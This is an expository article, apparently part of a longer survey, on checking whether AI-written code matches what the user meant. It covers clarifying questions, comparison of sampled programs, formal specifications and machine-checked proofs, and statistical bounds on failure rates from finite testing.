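The user's "no" shows only that [2,2] is wrong, so the last reading in the table is still possible, though few people would mean that by "shared elements". In another version of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test can type the correct output. Typing [2] would leave only the first of the three readings.

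### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list. Each task came with four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct solution from the benchmark. Participants had to say which program was correct, if any.

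For one task, a participant saw all five programs straight away. Before seeing any programs, they judged whether two tests were right for another task, and typed the expected outputs of two tests for a third. These answers removed some of the programs, and the participant then saw the rest. The researchers varied which task went with which version, so that an easy task wouldn't favour one version.

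Participants chose correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% when they judged tests, and 64% when they typed outputs. Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and each percentage is based on only about 15 choices. Participants also reported less mental effort with either version of TiCoder and took no longer.

The design helped TiCoder, because the researchers had picked tests that would remove one or two faulty programs if participants answered correctly. They also explained to participants what each function should do. The study is therefore evidence that well-chosen tests help people judge code when they know what they want. It didn't measure how often such tests reveal that a model has misread someone's own request.

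To try more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues used a benchmark's reference solution instead of a user to get correct answers to every question. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the first program GPT-4 offered was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five. Some of this gain probably came from discarding programs with coding mistakes, since the tests reject these along with misreadings. TiCoder also can't find a correct program if the model never wrote one, and for about 13% of the problems, none of GPT-4's 100 programs was correct.

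### How often do models ask?

A model can also ask a question in words before it writes any code. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. One model asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another sorted the list by ID without asking.

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) was an early attempt to make models ask clarifying questions when needed. It samples several programs and treats a request as ambiguous if the programs behave differently, then has the model write questions about the differences. But programs can also differ because one contains a coding mistake, so the model sometimes asks about requests that are clear.

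In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted information from 419 programming problems to measure how often models ask useful questions. One of the altered problems is to output "the square of A + B". For A = 2 and B = 3, the answer could be 25, if the sum is squared, or 7, if only A is squared. The problems had 1.65 such gaps on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 when it reasoned first. When a problem had one gap, the best model asked about it 30% of the time. When there were two, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

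Some of these gaps could perhaps have been filled without asking the user. In one problem, the deleted sentence says that a stack of cards is never empty when the program has to remove a card. The remaining text says that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations, so a careful reader could infer the deleted fact. The model that failed started with an empty stack, which contradicts the text.

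Newer models still miss most of the gaps. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CONTRA* that GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions in this benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Their method, also called CONTRA, raised these figures to 37% and 44%. It has the model list possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. The model then writes three programs for each answer. CONTRA keeps a question only if, for some input, at least two programs for one answer produce the same output and at least two for the other answer agree on a different output. Requiring this agreement makes a single coding mistake less likely to produce a needless question.

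Better questions improved the code only slightly. GPT-5.5 solved 62.5% of the incomplete problems with ordinary prompting and 64.6% with CONTRA, although CONTRA more than doubled the number of key questions asked. The model may often have guessed the missing details correctly, or memorized the original problems, which are public.

The benefit can be much larger when a request leaves out more. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from SWE-bench issues and found that letting models ask about them improved performance by up to 74%. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from paid freelance jobs on Upwork and instructed models to question a simulated client before coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start.

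Getting an answer doesn't guarantee that the model understands it. Li and colleagues also quizzed the models on the requirements after the conversation, and each model answered incorrectly on between 2.8% and 6.4% of those the client had fully explained. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, since it knew all the requirements and another model checked its replies before the coding model saw them.

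### When every program shares the misreading

Comparing programs can expose a misreading only if the model sometimes writes a program that follows a different reading. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the model never did. The request was to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which is ambiguous in the same way as the request to remove duplicates. The intended program deletes all copies of any connection that occurs more than once, but all 20 programs DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy.

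Suppose the connections are A–B, B–C and A–B again. The intended result is B–C alone, but all 20 programs return A–B and B–C. A method that looks for disagreement would classify the request as clear. Under TiCoder's rule, every test would score 0, because the programs would all pass it or all fail it. If TiCoder showed the user a test with this input and the output A–B and B–C, the user would reject it, and TiCoder would discard all 20 programs. The user could therefore still expose the misreading, but comparing the programs would not show that this input is worth asking about.

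The request in this case included an example of the intended result. All 20 programs failed it, so the misreading was easy to detect by running them on the example, as μFiX does (Section 5). Without the example, the agreement among the 20 programs would have looked like evidence that the model had understood the request.

Taking more samples helps if the model sometimes writes a program that follows the intended reading. For another request, only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs did. At that rate, the chance that no program follows the intended reading is 35% with 10 independent samples and 12% with 20.

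Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used disagreement between programs to calculate a minimum error rate. If every input has exactly one right output, two programs that disagree can't both be right. So if pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, at least 15% of the programs' outputs are wrong on average. Agreement gives no similar guarantee, and disagreement proves less if the user would accept several outputs, such as the shared elements in any order.

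Valentin and colleagues then compared ten programs per problem from each of 16 models. The programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the problems where at least one output was wrong. On problems where they never disagreed, 19% of the outputs on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval were still wrong. These figures include shared coding mistakes as well as shared misreadings. Comparing 50 programs from GPT-4o instead of 10 raised the detection rate on MBPP from 72% to 81%.

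CONTRA partly avoids the problem because it starts with possible answers instead of a sample of programs. If the model identifies both meanings of "repeating", it writes programs for both, even if it would normally use the same one every time. But the model still has to identify the second meaning.

SpecFix, Jia and colleagues' method, tries to remove the ambiguity without asking anyone. If some of the sampled programs pass the examples in the request, it rewrites the request to favour the largest group that passes them all. If none do, it has the model repair a program until it passes, then rewrites the request to match. SpecFix changed about 24% of the requests in two benchmarks. For those requests, the share of correct programs rose from about 46% to 61%, averaged over three models.

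Most of this improvement probably came from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on one benchmark, rewriting requests only to make the programs agree improved the score by 0.9%, while rewriting them only to fit the examples improved it by 4.2%. Doing both improved it by 6.8%. When a request has no examples, SpecFix favours the model's most common reading. If the user meant something else, the new text would state the misreading more clearly.

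### Wrong answers and too many questions

Users can also give wrong answers about what they want. In the study of TiCoder, one task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this test with the output 0 accepted it, but when participants had to supply the output, half of them answered 3, the first gap inside the list, even though they had a written description of the task. TiCoder treats the user's answer as correct, so it then discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question, and they warn that people might not have noticed the error if TiCoder had proposed 3.

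Needless questions take up the user's time and may make them less careful. With GPT-5-mini, only 14% of ClarifyGPT's questions in the CONTRA experiments concerned a gap on the benchmark's list, so a user would answer about seven questions for each useful one, compared with about three for CONTRA. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levels off or declines as models ask more questions, while the burden on users grows. It argues that a good question must be relevant to the task and one the user can answer. A person who reports a bug, for example, may know what the program should do but not which internal function should do it.

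The user may also never see the input that would expose the misreading. In the shared-elements example, the user is asked about repeats only if one of the generated tests contains a repeated number. Larger programs have more of these rare cases, and Lahiri notes that sampling many versions of a large program takes a lot of computation.

It takes less work to write one program and show the user the choices it makes. Fang and colleagues built a plugin that does this for the coding agent Claude Code. In one demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a software library. The agent's code could also enable other formats, such as zstd, and the plugin asked the user to confirm this. Across 40 tasks, the plugin listed 262 choices, 44% of which came only from its review of the code, not from the agent's report. The user still has to read the list and notice which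 choices are wrong.

### Translating the code back into words

Another way to find a misreading is to have a model describe the finished program in ordinary language and compare the description with the request. μFiX and Specine do this (Section 5), and Lahiri suggests comparing code with its documentation as one of several checks. The comparison can reveal that a program does something quite different from what the user requested. But a vague description, like a vague restatement (Section 7), fits more than one reading. The model that compares the texts may also misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

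Jia and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in μFiX. The task was to calculate the surface area of a pyramid from its base and height, but the request didn't specify whether "height" meant the vertical height or the slant height, measured along a sloping side. An example in the request fitted only the slant height. DeepSeek-V3 used the vertical height, and when its result didn't match the example, μFiX's analysis attributed the difference to rounding. The analysis correctly described the total area as the area of the base plus the area of the sides, but this is true whichever height the program uses.

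For a pyramid with a square base of side 6 and a height of 4, the surface area is 84 if 4 is the slant height and 96 if it is the vertical height. A user who knows the right answer for one pyramid can tell which height the program uses from its output, without reading the code.

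## Does a machine-checked proof settle the matter?

One output can show which height a program uses for one pyramid. It can't show that the program is right for every pyramid, but a proof can. Section 2 gave an informal proof that a program removes duplicates from every list. A computer can check such a proof if someone writes it and the specification in a formal language.

### How a short proof covers every list

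This Python function follows the drop-all reading:

```python
def drop_all(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

The program goes through the list and keeps only the numbers that occur exactly once. Section 1's formal specification for the drop-all user wrongly accepted [1,1,3,4], and adding a rule against repeats fixes this. The specification then requires that the result contains every number that occurs exactly once in the input, no other numbers, and no repeats.

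The proof that the function meets this specification works for any list. The function adds a number to the result only after checking that it occurs exactly once in the list, so every number in the result occurs exactly once in the list. Conversely, if a number occurs exactly once, the function reaches it, the check succeeds, and the function adds it to the result. It adds the number only once because the number appears at only one position. None of these steps depends on a particular list, so they hold for [1,2,3,2,4], for [2,2,2], and for lists of a billion numbers.

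In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the specification, the program and the steps of the proof are all formulas. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. With other tools, such as Dafny, the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the tool searches for a proof automatically.

If the kernel has no errors, a machine-checked proof is a sound check of code against a formal specification. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. A model's explanation of its code (Section 7) offers no such protection, since a reader may accept one that is plausible but wrong.

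The check is not complete, because program correctness is undecidable (Section 2), and in practice a proof may exist that nobody finds. Failing to find a proof is therefore little evidence that the program is wrong. A proof also depends on a formal description of the programming language and the computer. If that description is wrong about what happens when memory runs out, for example, the real program may fail in a way the proof rules out.

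### Cheap proofs of simple properties

For decades, the main objection to such proofs was how much work they took. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code meets its specification for every input. The code is only about 8,700 lines of C, but the proof took experts years, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026).

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 small test programs that pass data to the libraries, and show that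 each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. The guarantee assumes a particular kind of processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time.

These specifications needed almost no information about what any particular user wanted, because nearly everyone wants software not to crash. Anthropic could take them from existing tests that feed a library unusual data and check for failures. But like the check for division by zero in Section 2, such a proof can't distinguish keep-one code from drop-all code.

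When a theorem is famous, mathematicians already agree on what it states. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person can trust the result without reading them all, but has to check that the final statement is Fermat's. That statement is short: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Anthropic also compared it with the version that mathematicians had already written for Lean's main library. A request for a program rarely comes with an agreed formal statement, so someone, increasingly a language model, has to write one.

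### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a user asks a model to "remove duplicates", meaning that every item that appears more than once should be dropped, and the model takes it to mean keeping one copy of each. The model can write code and a specification that both keep one copy, along with a valid proof that the code meets the specification. The kernel will accept the proof, but the user will still get the wrong program. As with the 20 programs in Section 8 that shared a misreading, agreement among the model's outputs doesn't show that any of them matches what the user meant. Lahiri holds that only the user can judge a specification, and therefore regards checking specifications as the central bottleneck.

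A specification can also be wrong when the model has the right general idea. Lahiri gives the example of a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would get a valid proof, because an empty list has no elements that could violate either requirement.

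The error lies in one logical connective. The specification says that being in the result implies being in both arrays, and it should say that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both. For the arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], with the rule against repeats in force throughout, the two versions compare as follows:

| Output | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | Accepted | Accepted |
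| [3,2] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2,5] | Rejected | Rejected |

The corrected version is still too weak for a user who wants the elements in their original order. It is too strong for a user who wants [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] to give [2,2], because it rejects that output. Replacing the connective fixes a logical error but doesn't show which of these users made the request.

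Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar error in mathematics, from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false step to translate into Lean: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made x a natural number, which the original step did not require.

This small addition makes the false step provable. The powers of 3 with natural exponents are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so none equals 5. In logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true when its condition can never hold, and a valid proof needs to show only that. Such a proof would be correct, but it would establish nothing about the actual solution of 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, which is about 1.46. All the specially trained translation models in the benchmark silently made changes of this kind, and the ones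 that translated true statements best made them most often.

Program specifications can be empty in the same way. If a specification requires a correct result only for lists that are both empty and longer than three numbers, every program meets it because no such list exists.

The proof may also concern the wrong program. When their tools can't handle a programming language, people often have a model translate the code before they reason about it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the code that Etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its copies consistent. Claude instead produced something very close to the published description of Raft, the general method that Etcd uses. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code.

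### Testing a specification before proving anything

A specification can be tested much like a program, and Lahiri recommends using pairs of inputs and outputs. These tests don't require a finished program. If the specification rejects an output known to be correct, it is too strong. To check whether it is too weak, a tester changes a correct output to make it wrong and sees whether the specification rejects it.

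Section 1's original drop-all specification, without the rule against repeats, shows how this works. Starting from [1,3,4], the right output for [1,2,3,2,4], a tester might delete the 4, insert a 2 or repeat the 1. The specification rejects the first two altered outputs but accepts the third, [1,1,3,4], which shows that the specification is too weak. It also accepts [4,3,1], which is a fault only if the user cares about order. Lahiri's measure is the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects. It doesn't require the specification to reject them all, since some may be acceptable.

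This kind of testing exposed the fault in the common-elements specification. In the same evaluation, it also found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Even experts fluent in formal languages can therefore fail to notice that a specification accepts an empty list.

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, alter the program instead of its output. They insert small errors, such as a changed operator, into a correct program and calculate the share of faulty versions that violate the specification. To test this measure, they compared it with human judgements of whether 20 specifications were complete. The eight judged complete scored 0.91 on average, and the 12 judged incomplete scored 0.77. Scores for the incomplete ones varied widely, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a specification is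 complete.

A specification that rejects every program would get a perfect score on this test, so the test is useful only alongside another that detects specifications that are too strong. Both tests also cover only finitely many cases, so a specification may accept the right output on every tested input and reject it on another. The altered outputs also may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

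More fundamentally, the tests need correct expected outputs, which must come from someone who knows the intent. If the tester believes that [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,2,3,4], the test will reject a correct drop-all specification. But judging an output is much easier than judging a formula. A user who can't read Dafny can still say that [1,3,4] is right and [1,1,3,4] is wrong, as users do when TiCoder shows them tests (Section 8).

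An incomplete specification can also be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a large collection of real bugs from Java projects.

### What COINS measured

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used both kinds of test to compare six models, the newest from late 2025. Their method, COINS, covers the 164 HumanEval problems. For each one, the models received a description and a correct Python program, and wrote a specification in Rocq.

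One of the problems is to sort only the numbers at every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others where they are, so [5,6,3,4,8,9,2] should become [2,6,3,4,8,9,5]. The human-written specification requires that the output is a rearrangement of the input, that the numbers at the other positions stay the same, and that those at every third position are in ascending order. Each requirement is needed. Without the one about rearrangement, for example, the specification would accept [0,6,3,0,8,9,0].

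A computer can't always evaluate such a specification by running it, because it may contain statements about all positions or all numbers. COINS therefore had a language model prove, for each test, that the output satisfies the specification, and had Rocq check the proof. Each problem had about 756 right outputs, plus 10 wrong ones from programs with inserted errors.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the best specifications. Of the 164 it wrote, 128 were valid Rocq, 100 had a proof for the first test, and 46 (28.05%) had proofs for all the right outputs. None of those 46 turned out to accept a wrong output. GPT-5 succeeded on 25 problems and Claude 4.5 Opus on 24.

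Yang and colleagues also had experts write and review a specification for every problem, and put these through the same tests. The best prover, again Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could confirm all the correct outputs for only 50 of them (30.49%). If most of the experts' specifications are right, a correct specification fails this test about 70% of the time, and the best model's 28% reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of its specifications. Among Gemini's specifications that were valid Rocq, 36% passed, compared with 30% of the experts', though Gemini may have written valid Rocq mainly for the easier problems.

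The number of proofs explains part of the difficulty. Even a prover with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass 756 in a row only about 47% of the time.

Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed attempt may be due to either the specification or the prover. This ambiguity also makes their test for overly weak specifications less reliable. A specification passes if the model fails to prove that it accepts a wrong output. If the model instead judges that the specification rejects the output, COINS doesn't require a proof. Across the six models, all 107 specifications that reached this stage passed. They may all have been strict enough, but a test that couldn't detect weak specifications would have given the same result.

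COINS provides even less evidence about misreadings, because each model saw a correct program along with the description. Yang and colleagues found that models failed mostly by writing invalid Rocq, for instance by confusing two number types, rather than by choosing the wrong behaviour. One would expect this if the models had already learned the right behaviour from the program.

### How SWE-Proof builds its specifications

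A harder test is to give a model only an issue and the existing code. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) does this with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The group, which is not the one behind SpecEval (Section 7), first had to produce a trustworthy formal specification for each task.

An agent wrote these specifications using information that a model solving the task would not have. It saw the issue, the developers' patch, the old code and the hidden tests. It also translated both the old and the repaired code into a language that a verifier can handle. The repaired code had to satisfy the specification, and the old code had to violate it. Ma and colleagues repeated this for three verifiers: Nagini (which checks Python with type annotations), Velvet (which works inside Lean) and Lean on its own.

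In one task, the plotting library matplotlib cuts off part of a histogram because it calculates the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch one. Without the second requirement, a box that is far too large would satisfy the specification, just as the empty list satisfied the one for common elements.

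A repair often calls other functions in the project, and proving properties of all of them would take too long. When necessary, the agent instead wrote assumptions about what these functions do and tested them by running the functions on many inputs. For 350 of the 500 tasks, no verifier needed such assumptions.

Each specification then had to pass a series of checks:

- The pipeline changed the repaired code one operator at a time, and most of the changed versions had to fail verification.
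- Language models tried to write a wrong program that the specification would accept, and looked for correct behaviour that it would reject.
- The translated code had to agree with the real repaired code on at least 100,000 inputs.
- The specification could not reveal the developers' solution, such as the names of the functions they had changed.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that none of this can guarantee that a specification matches an intent expressed in ordinary language. They take the intent from the issue, the tests and the developers' patch, and aim for specifications strict enough that any program meeting them would pass the hidden tests. The specifications therefore have the same faults as those tests, including any requirements missing from the issue (Section 6).

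The assumptions about other functions and the translation of the code are also tested rather than proved, so the assumptions may be false and the translated code may differ from the Python code that people will run.

Some intentions don't fit this kind of specification. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to the 266 Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it worked with every verifier on 242. It failed with every verifier on 22 others, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code. The developers wanted those changes, which don't affect any value a function computes.

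### Does a correct specification help?

Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. This table shows how often its patches passed the hidden tests, averaged over the three verifiers where one was involved:

| What the model received besides the issue and the code | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, for checking code against a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
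| The files and functions to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

A correct formal specification raised the score by about 10 points. Showing the model only where to make changes raised it by 3.2 points, and the rest of the specification added the other 6.9.

The specification in structured English, which uses fixed sentence patterns but no logic, helped at least as much. So the model probably did better on the hidden tests because the specification gave it information about the developers' intent, which it might also have got by asking them (Section 8). Writing its own specification gave it no new information about their intent, and its score didn't improve.

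The hidden tests are only one measure, so Ma and colleagues also audited the patches that Opus 4.8 had written without help. For each patch that passed, a language model wrote new tests to look for an input on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' patch. It found such an input for 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%), which lowered the score from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues report the share overturned as 26.8%, but that is the drop in the score in percentage points.

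A patch can differ from the developers' and still do what the issue asks, so the audit doesn't show that all 134 patches were wrong. When people inspected such differences in the PatchDiff audit (Section 6), they usually could not decide whether the patch was wrong.

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. When they gave the model a formal specification and also required its code to pass verification, the score fell by only 0.9 points. When they gave it the structured English version and applied the audit, the score fell from 97.8% to 80.0%.

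These two falls are hard to compare because the patches faced different checks. Patches in the English group had to match the developers' patch on every input the auditor tried, while those in the formal group had to satisfy the specification, which may allow more than one behaviour. Ma and colleagues had tested the supplied specifications thoroughly, so passing verification is good evidence that the code is right, but the experiment doesn't show how the verified patches would have fared in the audit.

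When the model writes its own specification, a small fall in the score does not imply that nearly all the patches that passed the tests were right, so the reasoning applied to the supplied specifications fails here. Requiring the model's code to also pass verification against its own specification lowered the average score by only 0.1 points, from 84.8% to 84.7%. But about half of the self-written specifications failed a separate audit, even on the tasks the model had solved, so many of the proofs were valid but relied on an inadequate specification.

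### Specifications that leave part of the request out

To find out what was wrong with such specifications, Ma and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the model wrote a specification and a program that satisfied it, but no patch. Three language models audited each specification, which passed if at least two of them found no fault. The pass rate was 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean, an average of about 56%.

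| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| It does not cover all the behaviour that the issue requires | 42.5% |
| It rejects correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| It accepts wrong programs for the functions it covers | 3.9% |
| It excludes inputs that the program should handle | 3.1% |
| It makes a false assumption about another function | 1.9% |

The most common fault by far was a lack of faithfulness. Suppose a user wants an address book to remove duplicates when it imports contacts and when someone adds a contact by hand. A specification might be neither too strong nor too weak in describing the import, but leave out contacts added by hand. A proof would then guarantee that the import works, but the program could still keep duplicates that were added by hand.

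The model may make this kind of omission because it didn't realise that the request covered both cases, or it may choose to leave one out because it was hard to express in the verifier's language. The audit doesn't distinguish between the two. The rate was highest with Nagini, at 52.2%, compared with about 38% for the other two verifiers. The issues were the same for all three, so the model's reading of the request can't be the only cause.

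Another result suggests that finding everything the request covers is a large part of the difficulty. When Ma and colleagues told the model which files and functions to change and had it write and verify its own specification, it succeeded on 91.1% of the tasks on average, compared with 88.2% when it had only the locations. The difference is about 15 tasks and may partly be chance, but the higher score also required a valid proof for each success.

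The quality of a specification also gives some evidence about whether the patch is right. When the model wrote both, 92.3% of its specifications failed the audit on tasks it didn't solve, compared with 50.5% on tasks it did. The model solved about 85% of the tasks, so its patches passed the hidden tests about 97% of the time when the specification passed the audit and about 75% of the time when it failed. A failed audit is only weak evidence against the code, because the model often wrote working code alongside a specification that left something out. Part of the correlation may also arise because hard issues lead to both bad specifications and bad patches.

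These figures depend on the auditors, which can make mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for the programming language Rust in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults. The 56% that passed may therefore include some that should have failed.

Showing the user sample outputs would help less when a specification leaves out part of the request than it would with the other faults. A tool can find a wrong output that a specification accepts, such as [1,1,3,4], and the user can reject it. But if the specification leaves out contacts added by hand, every output it describes may look right. To notice the gap, someone has to check that the specification covers each item in the request.

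## How much confidence can a finite number of checks give?

A machine-checked proof covers every input, but only for the behaviour in its specification. A user who has no proof, or who doubts that the specification is complete, usually has a finite record of tests the program passed and questions the model answered well. Section 2 showed that such a record can't prove a program correct. It can support a weaker claim, for instance that the program fails on fewer than 1% of the inputs it will receive, if the tests were a random sample of those inputs.

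### A definition of understanding that sampling can test

Leyton-Brown and Shoham designed their behavioural definition of understanding (Section 1) with sampling in mind. They describe a subject by a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a rule that scores each answer from 0 (ridiculous) to 1.

The examiner then chooses a passing grade, such as 0.7, and a ceiling on the rate of ridiculous answers, such as 0.001. For a question q drawn at random from the distribution, a system understands the subject if

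- the expected value of score(q, answer) is at least the passing grade, and
- the probability that score(q, answer) = 0 is at most the ceiling.

The distribution can give more weight to questions that are common, important or difficult. If a question is in the set, its natural rephrasings should be too, so that a system can't pass by knowing only one wording. The answer "I don't know" gets a low score for 1 + 1 and a high score for an unsolved problem.

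The ceiling on the rate of ridiculous answers can't be zero, because no finite sample can distinguish a system that never gives one from a system that does so extremely rarely. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest deriving the ceiling from the number of questions the system should get through without a ridiculous answer. If it should have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, its rate r must satisfy (1 - r)<sup>100</sup> ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.05%. For 1,000 questions, the limit is about 0.005%.

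This definition allows ordinary errors, so it suits whole subjects better than single specifications (Section 1). But an examiner can adapt it by treating each input to the program as a question and scoring the output 1 if the user would accept it and 0 otherwise. Every wrong output then counts as ridiculous, and the ceiling becomes a limit on the program's failure rate.

### How many questions are enough?

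Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average score on a sample is likely to be from the true average. If an examiner draws n questions independently, the probability that the sample average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most e<sup>-2nt²</sup>. To keep this probability to 5% for t = 0.05, n must be at least ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), which is about 600. So if a model averages 0.80 on 600 random questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.75. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

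The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible questions, so a sample of 600 is as good for infinitely many questions as for a million. Agarwal's point that finitely many queries can't separate two systems that differ only on other inputs (Section 3) still holds, but if the systems differ on many inputs, a random sample will probably include at least one of those inputs.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a related formula, the Chernoff bound, which is more precise when the average is close to 0 or 1. For a score of 0.9 on 100 questions, it puts the true average above 0.81, compared with 0.78 for Hoeffding's inequality. Their appendix compares the two but leaves out the 2 in Hoeffding's exponent, so its version would require about 1,200 questions where 600 are enough.

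If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random trials is (1 - p)<sup>n</sup>. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so an examiner who sees 300 passes and no failures can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, n passes with no failures rule out a failure rate above about 3/n at that confidence, because the remaining 5% is 1/20 and the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

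| Random trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Meeting the 0.05% ceiling thus takes about 6,000 trials without a ridiculous answer, although the ceiling was only meant to make a run of 100 questions safe. If three answers are ridiculous, the Chernoff bound raises the number of trials required to about 19,000.

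A system can also clearly fail the test. Ten ridiculous answers in 1,000 put the true rate above 0.37%, far above the ceiling. One in 100 is the same proportion but is inconclusive, because the true rate could still be as low as 0.01%. In such cases, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure is to draw no conclusion and ask more questions.

They estimate that 1,000 questions are often enough for the average score and 10,000 for the rate of ridiculous answers. If people mark the answers at $10 each, marking 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again whenever the developers retrain the model. Testing a short program is much cheaper if a computer can mark the outputs. A computer can run a duplicates program on 6,000 short lists in well under a second.

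The 95% confidence level means that the method goes wrong at most 5% of the time, but repeated testing can raise that rate. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random trials. If a coding agent writes up to 20 such programs and stops when one passes, the chance that one passes is 63%. The final trials should therefore be ones that the agent did not use to choose the program, as with benchmarks (Section 5).

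### What an explanation can save

Teachers ask students to explain their answers because a good explanation shows how they would answer similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham turn this idea into a calculation. They count only unambiguous procedures as explanations, such as code, an equation or a table that the system looked up, so a convincing paragraph does not qualify.

In their example, half the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. The system supplies its procedure for multiplying, which settles its score on that half, so only its literature score is uncertain. An error of 0.10 in the literature average changes the overall average by only 0.05, so the examiner needs 150 literature questions instead of 600 mixed ones. If the multiplication procedure never gives ridiculous answers, 3,000 clean answers about literature can also replace 6,000 mixed ones, because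 a 0.1% rate of ridiculous answers in literature is a 0.05% rate overall.

This saving assumes that the system used the procedure it describes and that it applies this procedure reliably to every question the procedure fits. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption the more optimistic one. Even the first may be false when the system explains itself in words, because a model's account of its reasoning may be unfaithful (Section 7). The examiner also has to know which questions the procedure covers and how well it works on them.

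When a model responds to a request with code, the code meets the two assumptions about the system almost automatically, because the computer runs the same code on every input. The tester still needs to know how often the code fails, and a proof can settle this for some of the inputs. Suppose 90% of a user's lists contain no repeats, and someone proves that the program leaves all such lists unchanged, as it should. The tester then needs to sample only from the other 10%. If 600 of those lists produce no failure, the failure rate among them is below 0.5%, so the overall rate is below 0.05%. Without the proof, establishing that overall rate would take 6,000 trials.

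### Does the sample match the inputs that matter?

All these limits apply only to inputs from the distribution that the tester sampled. For example, suppose a tester checks whether a program follows the drop-all reading by running it on lists of 100 random 32-bit integers. Only about one such list in 870,000 contains a repeated number, so a program that keeps one copy of each number would pass 6,000 trials more than 99% of the time. The tester could correctly conclude that the program fails on fewer than 0.05% of lists like these. But someone who asks for a program to handle repeated numbers probably has lists that contain them, and this program would get those lists wrong.

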